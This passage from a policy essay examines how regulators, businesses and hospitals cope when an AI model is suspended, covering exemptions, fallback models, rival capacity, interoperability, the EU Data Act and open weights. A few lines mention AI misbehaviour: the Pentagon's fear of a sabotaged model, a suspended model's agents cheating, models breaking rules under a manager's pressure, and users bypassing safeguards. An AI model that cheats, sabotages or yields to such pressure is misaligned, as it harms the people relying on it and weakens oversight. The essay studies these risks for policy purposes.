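Some users will need more time than even a long window allows. The Pentagon's March memo allowed exemptions from the 180-day window only for "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists", and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News reports that the chief information officer had to approve each exemption. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

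The same memo told officials to remove Claude from the most critical systems first, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, even though these also had the best claim to an exemption. This sequence fits the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage, because a sabotaged model would do the most harm in those systems. A hospital might be in the same position if its triage model began to misjudge patients, because needing the model would not justify continuing to use it.

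Exemptions make more sense when the danger comes from customers who are not exempt. Suppose critical users account for half the migration cost and half the 200 that a sudden stop would cost, but only 1% of the harm. At h = 9, a single window for everyone costs 180. Cutting off ordinary customers at once costs 100 and giving critical users about 71 days costs 13, for a total of 113. The 1% estimate would be far too low if attackers could take over a hospital's account.

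Each exemption should have an end date and a condition, such as a tested replacement by a certain week. Without them, a temporary exemption can easily become permanent. The approving official also needs enough staff to answer quickly. A hospital that waits six weeks for a decision loses time it might have used to switch to a replacement, or may stop working on the switch because it expects to be granted the exemption.

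### New customers and the temptation to wait

A regulator should bar new customers from using a model as soon as it announces the model's withdrawal. Developers already do something similar. Google closed Gemini 1.5 to new projects in April 2025, nearly five months before it retired the model, and Microsoft stops offering an ageing model to new customers while existing customers keep access. The rule does little harm, since new customers can choose another model before they have built anything.

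The Pentagon's experience suggests that a ban on new customers is too narrow. The staff who were slow to give up Claude were existing users who were still building new workflows with it, and each new workflow added to the work of leaving. The ban should therefore also cover new products and new fine-tuned versions, though a developer can see only some of these in its own records and would have to rely on customers to report the rest.

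Waiting can be sensible for an individual customer. Suppose switching now would cost 10 and switching in a rush at the end would cost 25. A customer that waits pays nothing if the government changes its mind, so waiting costs less on average if the chance of a reversal is above 60%. If the customer expects an extension that would reduce the cost of a late switch to 12, that threshold falls to about 17%.

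Federal agencies had plenty of encouragement to make this bet. The Pentagon moved its own deadline twice, and the president had repeatedly postponed the TikTok ban the year before. On 4 March, five days after the order, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract terms and writing that they were "very close". As late as 3 September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The district court had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, and a judge could still have made agencies undo the change. An agency that had moved early might have felt foolish if the Pentagon had dropped the ban or a judge had reversed it.

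A regulator can't promise that a court will uphold its order, but it can make delay less attractive. It could set intermediate deadlines, for example an inventory after two weeks and a tested substitute after six, and consider extensions only for customers that had met them. It could also charge for extra time, or allow the old model only for the task that wasn't ready. These conditions would have penalized the agency that was delaying in the hope of a settlement, but not one held up in a certification queue.

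Extensions should go to individual customers, since postponing the date for everyone rewards those who did nothing to prepare. If many customers ask for more time because no rival has the capacity to take them, the regulator has probably set the window too short and should say so openly. Otherwise customers will take the delay as a sign that the next deadline will move too.

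## Fallback models

A fallback model is a model prepared in advance to take over another model's work. Notice of a suspension helps customers only if they have something to move to, and a regulator facing an acute danger would give no notice. In that case, the replacement must be ready before the order comes. People or older software can also serve as a fallback, and for some work they are the better choice.

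### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Speed | Cost | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier model | Minutes, if it is still running | Often less than the newer model | Somewhat worse, in familiar ways | May share the fault or fall under the same order |
| A rival's model | Minutes if tested, otherwise days or weeks | A second contract and a second set of tests | Similar on average, with different mistakes | May share the fault, but less likely to fall under the same order |
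| A model the customer hosts | Minutes if the machines are running, otherwise weeks or months | Hardware and staff, even when idle | Usually behind the best hosted models | No supplier can switch it off, but the customer must provide the safeguards |
| People or older software | Hours, if the staff and skills remain | High for each task | Good for a limited amount of work | Avoids faults that AI models share |

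An earlier model is usually the easiest fallback. Aesop Academy (2026) gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly twice the price of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. A business that sent 100 million tokens a month to Fable 5 and received 20 million back would have paid $2,000 a month. The same traffic would have cost about $1,000 on Opus 4.8, although an older model may need more attempts to finish a task.

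Hosting a small model can be cheap, but hosting a large one can be very expensive. The smaller version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and the larger version fits on a single 80 GB graphics card, according to Kilo, a company that sells a coding tool. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 20 such cards, with no room left for customers' requests. Renting the model by the token would reduce the $2,000 bill to about $60, at the prices Kilo quotes. But a business that rents an open model from a cloud company depends on a supplier again, so it loses the main advantage of hosting.

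Of all the fallbacks, firms most easily overestimate people. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 10,000 messages a day and a trained employee can answer 80. Replacing the assistant would take 125 employees. If the company has kept 25, they can answer a fifth of the messages, and the company needs to decide in advance which ones to prioritize. That may be enough if most messages are about delivery times and a few are from customers whose bank cards have been stolen.

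### How automatic switching works

Many businesses put a program called a router between their product and the models it uses. The router sends each request to the first model on a list. If it gets an error, or no answer within a few seconds, it sends the request to the next model. When this works, the user notices only a short pause.

Anthropic's API has a built-in fallback option. *Refusals and fallback*, from Anthropic, explains that a developer who sends a request to Fable 5 can name Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and the API will retry the request there if Fable 5's safety filters decline it. But documentation from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, states that only a refusal by a safety filter triggers the switch, so it probably would not have helped developers when Anthropic disabled Fable 5. The fallback must also come from a list of permitted models, and those that Anthropic's *Fallback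 credit* names for Fable 5 are all Anthropic's own. If an order covered all of Anthropic's models, the API would have nothing to switch to.

Fable 5's refusals reach the developer's program as successful responses, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A router that checks only for errors would therefore pass them on to the user. A business that wants protection against both refusals and shutdowns has to program and test for each.

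During the June 2026 suspension, new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to another Claude model, because Anthropic controls which model those products use. Developers at other companies specify the model in every request their software sends, so requests to Fable 5 returned errors until they changed the code. The change might be a single line, but the order arrived after 5 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, and a small company might have had nobody at work to make the change before Monday.

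Anthropic could have sent developers' requests to Opus 4.8 too, and most developers would probably have been grateful. But an insurer that had tested its claims software only on Fable 5 might prefer an error to a weekend of decisions by a model it had never checked. The insurer's staff would notice an error, but they might not notice that the software had started rejecting valid claims.

Customers should therefore decide in advance, for each task, whether to switch to another model or stop if they lose the one they use. A marketing agency would choose to switch for every task. A hospital might let another model draft its letters but have nurses take over triage. Developers could offer this choice through a setting much like the one for refusals, and a regulator could require them to do so without burdening them much.

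### Why an untested fallback may fail

A fallback needs five things to be in order at once. The business needs a valid account with the other provider and a high enough request limit. Its instructions must suit the new model, its databases and tools must connect to it, and somebody must know how to make the switch. A plan can be unreliable even though each part looks sound. In an invented example where each of the five has an independent 90% chance of being in order, the fallback works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If testing raises each chance to 99%, it works 95% of the time.

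The fallback may also appear to work when it doesn't. Shelby warns that a model can keep answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse, for example because a supplier has changed the model. Software that checks only whether the service is running won't detect the decline. Shelby recommends testing the model on cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many mistakes count as a failure.

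Much of this testing is cheap. The business with the $2,000 bill could send copies of 2% of its requests to Opus 4.8 for about $20 a month. The main expense would be paying someone to compare the answers. But the business can't tell from a small sample whether the account's limit is high enough for all the traffic or whether the night staff know what to do, so it also has to run everything on the fallback for a day.

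### Whether rivals have enough capacity

Even a well-tested fallback to a rival's model is useless if the rival's servers are full. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all traffic and two rivals handle 30% each, with each rival using 80% of its capacity. Each rival could serve 30/0.8 = 37.5% of all traffic, so it has room for another 7.5%. If a regulator shuts down the largest developer, the two rivals can absorb 15% of all traffic, leaving 25% unserved.

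To absorb all 40 points, each rival would need enough capacity for 50 points. It would then normally use only 60% of its servers, and no developer would leave so many idle in case a competitor's customers needed them.

The shortage need not affect hospitals. If critical uses make up 2% of the largest developer's traffic, they need 0.8 points of capacity, and the rivals have 15 to spare. But unless some of that capacity is reserved for critical uses, it will go to whoever arrives first or pays most. A marketing agency that can switch in an afternoon could take it while a hospital is still checking its triage software.

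The suspended developer's servers would also stand idle. Cloud companies own many of them and could rent them to rivals, which would first have to install their models and perhaps adapt them to different chips. The shortage would therefore probably be worst in the first days, when customers would also have had the least time to adjust.

Withdrawing a single version avoids most of this problem, because the developer can run the previous version on the same machines. None of the 40 points has to move to a rival. If the older model needs less computing power, as its lower price may indicate, the developer could have spare capacity. The June order cut off every user of the two models it named, but customers could still use Anthropic's others.

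An order should therefore name the versions that have the fault, and cover others only when there is reason to think they share it. An order against a developer's whole range makes sense if the developer itself is the problem, for instance because it falsified its safety tests, or if the danger is acute and the older models probably have it too. Otherwise, suspending the whole range would create a shortage for everybody because of a problem with one model.

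### Cursor's notice from OpenAI

A dispute over Cursor, a popular AI coding program, shows how a business with several suppliers copes when one leaves. Cursor lets users choose between models from different developers. In August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that 76 days was the longest notice the contract provided.

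Reuters' *OpenAI to end agreement with SpaceX's AI coding tool Cursor* (2026) confirms the notice and reports that the two companies were in talks. Nobody seems to have reported whether the shutoff happened on the proposed date, so the case is better evidence of how Cursor prepared than of how well it coped.

Cursor had at least spread its risk. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of its AI traffic at roughly 5%, Gear Live (2026) reports. The rest ran on models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Cursor itself. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI. But Anthropic had eleven weeks to make room for about 5% of one product's traffic. Absorbing overnight the traffic of a developer with 40% of the market would be far harder.

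Users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models also had a partial fallback. They could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor or go through a cloud provider such as Azure. According to an OpenAI help page, this works for Cursor's chat and for agents on the user's own computer, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automations. Cloud agents and automations often run unattended, so a user who had tested only the chat might not discover the gap until a nightly job failed.

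Cursor's remaining suppliers may not be dependable either. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) expects Cursor to rely more on Anthropic. In June 2025, Anthropic cut access for Windsurf, a similar coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy, with less than five days' notice. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor better than Windsurf because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. A business that relies on a rival needs a contract that reserves capacity and requires long notice. The law may not help, since Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those who are cut off, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

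Kilo credits Cursor's resilience to Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. But Kilo has an interest in promoting open models, and it declared that Cursor had "survived" well before the cutoff was due. A supplier that handled only 5% of the traffic would have been easy to lose anyway. Still, Composer protects Cursor in a way no contract could, because Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, cannot withdraw weights that Cursor already holds.

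### When the fallback has the same fault

A fallback model that works well may still have the defect that led to the order. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find before the June order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, many customers who left Fable 5 moved to a model with the same capability that had alarmed the government.

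When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request of this kind, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. This makes sense if officials mainly feared that people would get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its much greater abilities, which Opus 4.8 doesn't have, but not if the danger lay in finding those particular flaws. A regulator therefore has to say exactly what the fault is before anyone can judge whether a fallback shares it.

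The cause of a fault helps predict which other models will share it. If the fault is an ability to find flaws in code, any model that reads code well probably has it, so switching developers won't help. If a model learned falsehoods from bad training data, other models trained on the same data are suspect. A hole in a filter may affect only one product, and the same weights could be safe behind a better filter.

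A fallback is independent to the extent that it stays available when the first model is removed. Suppose a model and its fallback each have a 5% chance of suspension in a given year. If the two suspensions are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 0.25%. If half of all suspension orders against the first model also cover the fallback, the chance is at least 2.5%, ten times as high. A business that pays for a second model and assumes the suspensions are unrelated may greatly overestimate its protection.

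Whether a fallback is independent also depends on what makes the main model unavailable. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback when the government suspended Fable 5, but it would be useless if the government suspended all of Anthropic's models. A rival's model would survive that order but might fail in an outage at a cloud company that hosts both. An American order against every model above a certain level of ability would remove both fallbacks. Nurses who can still sort patients by hand could continue to do so in all these cases.

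Having people to fall back on matters even more when every model has the same serious fault. Suppose criminals could use any one of three models to cause the same 60 units of harm. Removing one model prevents none of that harm, because the criminals will use another. Removing all three prevents it, but leaves honest customers with no model to fall back on. A regulator that considers the models one at a time will therefore never act. Even if it considers them together, it will act only if customers can manage with older software or people.

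Anthropic's proposed scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards could encourage regulators to consider models one at a time. One of its four criteria is how far a method takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. That criterion is sensible for deciding whether one company should rush out a fix. But if regulators used it to decide on suspensions, a danger shared by every model would score low for each one.

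### Who has to prepare

Developers have mixed incentives to prepare fallbacks. They benefit from keeping an earlier model ready, because customers stay with them during a suspension and the regulator can more easily issue a narrow order. If they prepare customers to move to a rival, they lose business and make a wider order easier to issue. A regulator may therefore need only light rules for earlier models, but it can't rely on developers to arrange fallbacks to rival models.

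Where developers need a licence to offer a model, the licence could require them to keep the previous version running for, say, six months after each release. It could also require them to check that version quickly for any serious fault found in the new one, and to disclose which of their models have the same fault. Without a licensing system, the European Commission might obtain similar commitments through its structured dialogue with a provider.

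Some customers, mainly in finance, already have duties of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have and test exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as such technology. The Financial Conduct Authority has confirmed that the British rules on impact tolerances, the limits firms set for disruption, also cover AI. A bank does not need a second model to comply if it has enough trained staff to do the work.

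Britain's critical-third-party law of 2023 applies to suppliers instead. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. Shelby reports that commentators expect the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies. Designation would let regulators examine a supplier directly, which no single bank could do. But hospitals and schools would benefit only indirectly, because the law exists to protect the financial system.

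There is little evidence on whether firms comply with these duties for AI or what compliance costs. Shelby gives no figures for either, but suspects that many firms have not applied the resilience rules to their models. The staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share records with the staff who plan for disruption, so a model can pass every check without anyone considering what would happen if it became unavailable. Supervisors could learn a lot by asking each bank when it last ran a critical service without its main model, for how long, and what went wrong.

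Supervisors should also make banks test for something harder than an ordinary outage, such as a government withdrawing a model without notice for several weeks. After June 2026, a bank can hardly call that implausible. The test should assume that the bank's competitors lose the model too, because exit plans that would each work alone can fail when many banks use them at once. Even if every customer of the developer with 40% of the market had a tested plan to move to one of the two rivals, the rivals would have room for only 15 of those 40 percentage points. A supervisor could add up the capacity that banks' plans require from each rival and compare the total with what that rival has reserved.

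## Interoperability requirements

A hospital can use reserved capacity at a rival only if its software works with the rival's model. Governments could therefore require interoperability, the ability to replace one model with another through shared interfaces and formats.

Switching models involves three layers. The interface is how software sends requests to a model and how the model reaches tools such as a calendar. The customer's assets are the data, logs, fine-tuning examples and agent memory it has built up. Behaviour is what the model does with a request. A law can fairly easily require common interfaces and the export of assets. It is much harder to require behavioural portability, which means that prompts (written instructions to a model), agents and checks built for one model still give acceptable results on another.

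### Connecting software to another model

OpenAI's API request format became common early. Many rivals and hosts of open models now accept it, so a business can sometimes switch providers by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name.

Where suppliers use different formats, a gateway can accept requests in one format and rewrite them for each supplier. This saves work, but the gateway is one more service to depend on. If ten thousand businesses used the same gateway, its failure would cut them all off from every model at once.

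The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, does a similar job for tools. Without a common protocol, a company with five AI applications and 20 tools might need 100 connectors, one for each pair. With the protocol, it needs 25 programs, one client for each application and one server for each tool. The servers describe the tools and carry out requests, and they don't have to change when the company changes its model.

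Common formats mostly cover features that all suppliers share. They tend to leave out a supplier's own web search, stored conversations and safety settings, which often make it hard for customers to switch. A gateway can also convert a message's format correctly but lose its meaning, as might happen with Fable 5's refusals.

Common interfaces help most where dependence is already low. Suppose connecting to a new model takes up 3 of the translation agency's 5 switching days and 3 of the insurer's 40. If a common interface removed those days, the agency's loss in a 45-day suspension would fall from 90 to 63. The insurer's would fall only from 400 to 370, because it spends nearly all its switching time on tests.

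### Moving data and memory

A business that keeps its own copies of its prompts, test cases and fine-tuning examples can move them to any provider. Some assets are useless with a different model even if the business has a copy. For example, many companies search their documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Embeddings from one model are incompatible with those from another, so a company that switches models has to process the original documents again.

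An agent's notes on earlier work can also become less useful when a different model reads them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes an artificial task in which a Llama model and one of Alibaba's open Qwen models used each other's notes. With free-form notes, Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower using Llama's notes than using its own, while Llama's was 9.9 points higher using Qwen's. When both models filled in a fixed form instead, swapping notes changed neither model's accuracy by more than 0.11 points. The form was designed for this task, so real memories would probably transfer less well. Still, a hospital would be wise to have its agent store a patient's allergies in a labelled field.

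A model that takes over a task using another model's record of past steps can pick up habits as well as facts. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to copy the old one's way of working, such as how detailed its searches were. When a small Qwen model took over from a larger one, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7% with a summary. When the larger model took over from the small one, it did better with a summary (29.9%) than with the full record (23.7%), but not as well as when it had done all the work itself.

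After a leading model is suspended, most customers would probably move to a weaker one, so giving the replacement the old model's full record should help. But if the regulator suspended the model because its agents cheated, the replacement might learn to cheat from that record, a risk Choi and colleagues did not test. A customer in that position would be safer with a summary, even if its agent did worse for a while.

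### Reusing prompts on a new model

How much a business loses by reusing its old prompts depends on the task and the pair of models. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took prompts written for GPT-4o and used them unchanged on other models to solve programming problems. It then adapted the prompts with its own tool, in which GPT-5 compares good prompts for the two models on practice problems and applies the differences to a new prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

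| New model | Basic problems, old prompt | Basic problems, adapted | Contest problems, old prompt | Contest problems, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 98.4 | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7 | 79.9 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

GPT-4o solved 91.1% of the basic problems, so a customer that moved to Llama would have lost 22.4 percentage points. Adaptation would have recovered half of that loss. The other half presumably reflects Llama's weaker programming, which a better prompt can't do much about. Adaptation can also lower performance, as when another automatic tool cut Llama's score on the basic problems to 36.0%.

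The losses were much smaller in a simpler task at Amazon. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models extracted details such as colour and screen size from product listings. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 75.1 out of 100 with the reused prompt, 76.5 with an automatically adapted one and 76.6 with an expert-written one. Task descriptions carried over well, but instructions about answer format needed changing.

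The main gain was speed. Experts needed about 60 working days for each model, while the automated method finished within six days and needed two days of human work. One person doing the experts' work would not finish within a 45-day suspension. On two Claude models, however, the adapted prompts roughly tripled the cost of each request and improved the score by only about half a point.

Prompts tuned for one model don't reliably help or harm another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), tuned prompts improved the new model's results in 31 of 49 transfers, worsened them in 16 and made no difference in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average fall of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, but the models' individual answers differed from their usual ones about a tenth of the time.

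### Why a working connection is not enough

The best evidence against worrying too much is a real migration. Verint, a customer-service software company, runs a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. When its model, Claude 3 Haiku, neared retirement, Casey, Roberts and colleagues tried the existing prompt on newer models from several companies (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, 2026). Most answered more questions correctly than Haiku had, and rewriting the prompt for one of them brought no clear further gain.

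Two of the candidates, both open models from OpenAI, could not reliably produce the structured text that Verint's software needed. Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. Amazon's Nova Micro would have passed a check of format alone, but its accuracy on Verint's own questions was about nine percentage points below Haiku's.

Verint also had advantages that a sudden suspension would take away. It was replacing Haiku, an old, small model, so many newer models were better. Haiku was still running, so the team could use its answers as a standard. A business that lost its best model overnight would have no such standard unless it had saved the old model's answers to a set of questions.

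Ordinary questions may not reveal whether a replacement model follows the rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with the same role, memory and rules, and pressured them to break those rules in 12 regulated fields, for instance by having a manager insist. All three had said they would follow the rules, but some pairs differed significantly in how often they did. A bank should therefore test how a replacement behaves under pressure rather than rely on what it says it will do.

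Switching models mid-conversation creates a further difficulty because the new model has to continue from answers it did not write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues at NatWest, 2026) tested every pairing of nine models by having one write the final answer in a conversation another had begun. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 8 points lower when continuing from GPT-5-nano's answers than from its own, while GPT-5-nano scored 13 points higher when continuing from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Of the 72 switches, 18 had a significant effect on this test, although the connection worked every time. A gateway that changes models during an outage makes the same kind of switch, usually without telling the user.

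### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) is the nearest thing to an interoperability law for hosted models. Its switching rules cover cloud services sold to customers in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. They exempt test versions completely and services custom-built for one customer in part. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's edition of the rules, sets out the main limits:

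| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice that the customer must give | At most two months |
| Transition to the new service | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend it once |
| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |
| Exit charges | No more than the supplier's costs until 12 January 2027, then none |

The ban on exit charges leaves most of the cost of switching in place. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that a customer may still owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and must pay its own engineers to reconnect and test its software. A supplier may also still charge its actual costs for moving data to a second cloud used in parallel. The ban therefore helps customers that leave a supplier more than those that keep a second one ready as a fallback.

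The Act's closest rule to behavioural portability is "functional equivalence", which roughly means that the new service gives comparable results for the same input. But this rule applies only to basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, and only requires the old supplier to take reasonable steps to help. Suppliers of software and platforms must instead provide open interfaces free of charge and export the customer's data in a machine-readable format. Once the EU lists a common standard for their type of service, they have 12 months to become compatible with it.

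Whether hosted AI models fall under these rules is not settled. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses by the token probably does, because the customer is essentially buying computing power, and that the case is even stronger for models on cloud platforms such as Azure. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside the rules, like the music-streaming service that the European Commission's guidance gives as an example. On this reading, a hospital that uses an API would have switching rights, but an accounting firm whose staff draft letters in a consumer chatbot would not. This is one lawyer's opinion, and the EU's Court of Justice may disagree.

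Even a covered customer has no right to the model's weights. A developer could probably withhold a fine-tuned version too, since it contains the developer's trade secrets. The customer has a better claim to its own requests and the answers to them, because the Act's recitals count input and output data from the customer's use as exportable. An amending bill, part of the Digital Omnibus, would strengthen suppliers' right to refuse on trade-secret grounds. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the bill in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

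The Act's most serious gap for revocation is that its transition rules depend on the old service still running. The supplier must continue the service throughout the transition, but a suspension order would forbid that. A hospital would have a right to 30 days of help in moving off the suspended model, but it could not use the model during that time.

### What a rule for AI could add

An AI rule could let customers export their logs, fine-tuning examples and agent memory at any time, instead of only when they leave. It could also require developers to keep those files available for at least 30 days after a suspension, since a model can stop answering new requests without customers losing access to their existing data.

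The law could require critical users to save realistic cases with their current model's answers, and to test a substitute every few months in the way Shelby recommends. It could also require developers to sell these users small amounts of access for testing, without a full contract, and to drop contract terms that stop customers from using saved answers to check a replacement. It could not sensibly require one developer's model to behave like another's, and if such a rule succeeded, the models would be more likely to share faults.

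### Objections to common standards

A law can require suppliers to document their interfaces and export data in a usable format without choosing the format. The Data Act already does this for services that have no common standard. This approach answers the objection that a legal standard would freeze a fast-moving technology. The Model Context Protocol, for example, changed several times in its first year, and a legislature could hardly have kept up. But without a common format, a business must pay for translation between formats, though a gateway can do much of that work.

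Standards may also favour large developers, which can afford to comply and often wrote the format others must follow. But OpenAI's format spread without a law, and small rivals adopted it because it let customers try their models with little effort. Exempting small developers from the paperwork would reduce their burden, though the exemption should not cover those whose models triage emergency patients, since their customers would be among the hardest to move to another model.

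A more serious worry is that easy switching would send everyone to the same rival at once. Suppose again that the suspended developer handled 40% of all traffic, and that its rivals have room for 15 of those 40 points and can add one point a day by renting the idle servers. If customers moved at a steady pace over 40 days, the rivals would never run short of capacity. If all the customers moved on the first day, 25 points of traffic would have no model, and the rivals would need 25 days to add enough capacity for it.

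The instant move is still better overall. With the gradual move, the average customer waits 20 days, for a total loss of 800 point-days. With the instant move, the queue shrinks steadily from 25 points to zero, for a total loss of about 310 point-days. But hospitals could end up at the back of the queue, so critical uses need reserved capacity in addition to interoperability rules.

### Open weights as insurance

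The Data Act also gives customers the right to move to their own machines, where they could run an open model. This may be their strongest protection. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. It was the only finalist Verint could use in all four non-American regions it compared, counting those where Verint could host the model itself. An order to Alibaba would not switch off a copy on a customer's own servers.

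Nobody can recall released weights. A regulator that encourages customers to move to an open model might make their current model easier to revoke, but it gives up the power to withdraw the replacement later.

A hospital that downloads an open model adds little to this danger, because criminals could already download the same file. The risk comes from future releases. If thousands of businesses relied on open models as insurance, developers would have more reason to publish stronger ones, and those businesses would oppose limits on release. In the earlier example, preparation cut the disruption from 200 to 40, so revoking the model brought a net gain of 20. Suppose a dangerous open release would cause 300 units of harm that nobody could stop. If relying on open fallbacks raised the probability of such a release by over 7 percentage points, the added expected harm would exceed that gain.

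The loss of control also matters more for some faults than for others. If an open model assessed emergency patients incorrectly, the health regulator could order hospitals to stop using it, and they would almost certainly obey. The weights would still be on the internet, but no patient would depend on them. If the model helped people build weapons, ordering users to stop would not help, because the people building weapons would ignore the order.

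Open fallback models should therefore be no more capable than the work requires. Verint replaced a hosted model with one that has 32 billion weights, a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the new model answered customers' questions better. A health regulator could test a few models of that size for dangerous abilities and approve them for emergency triage. Hospitals could keep one ready on their own machines and, for everything else, use a rival's hosted model, which a regulator can still switch off.
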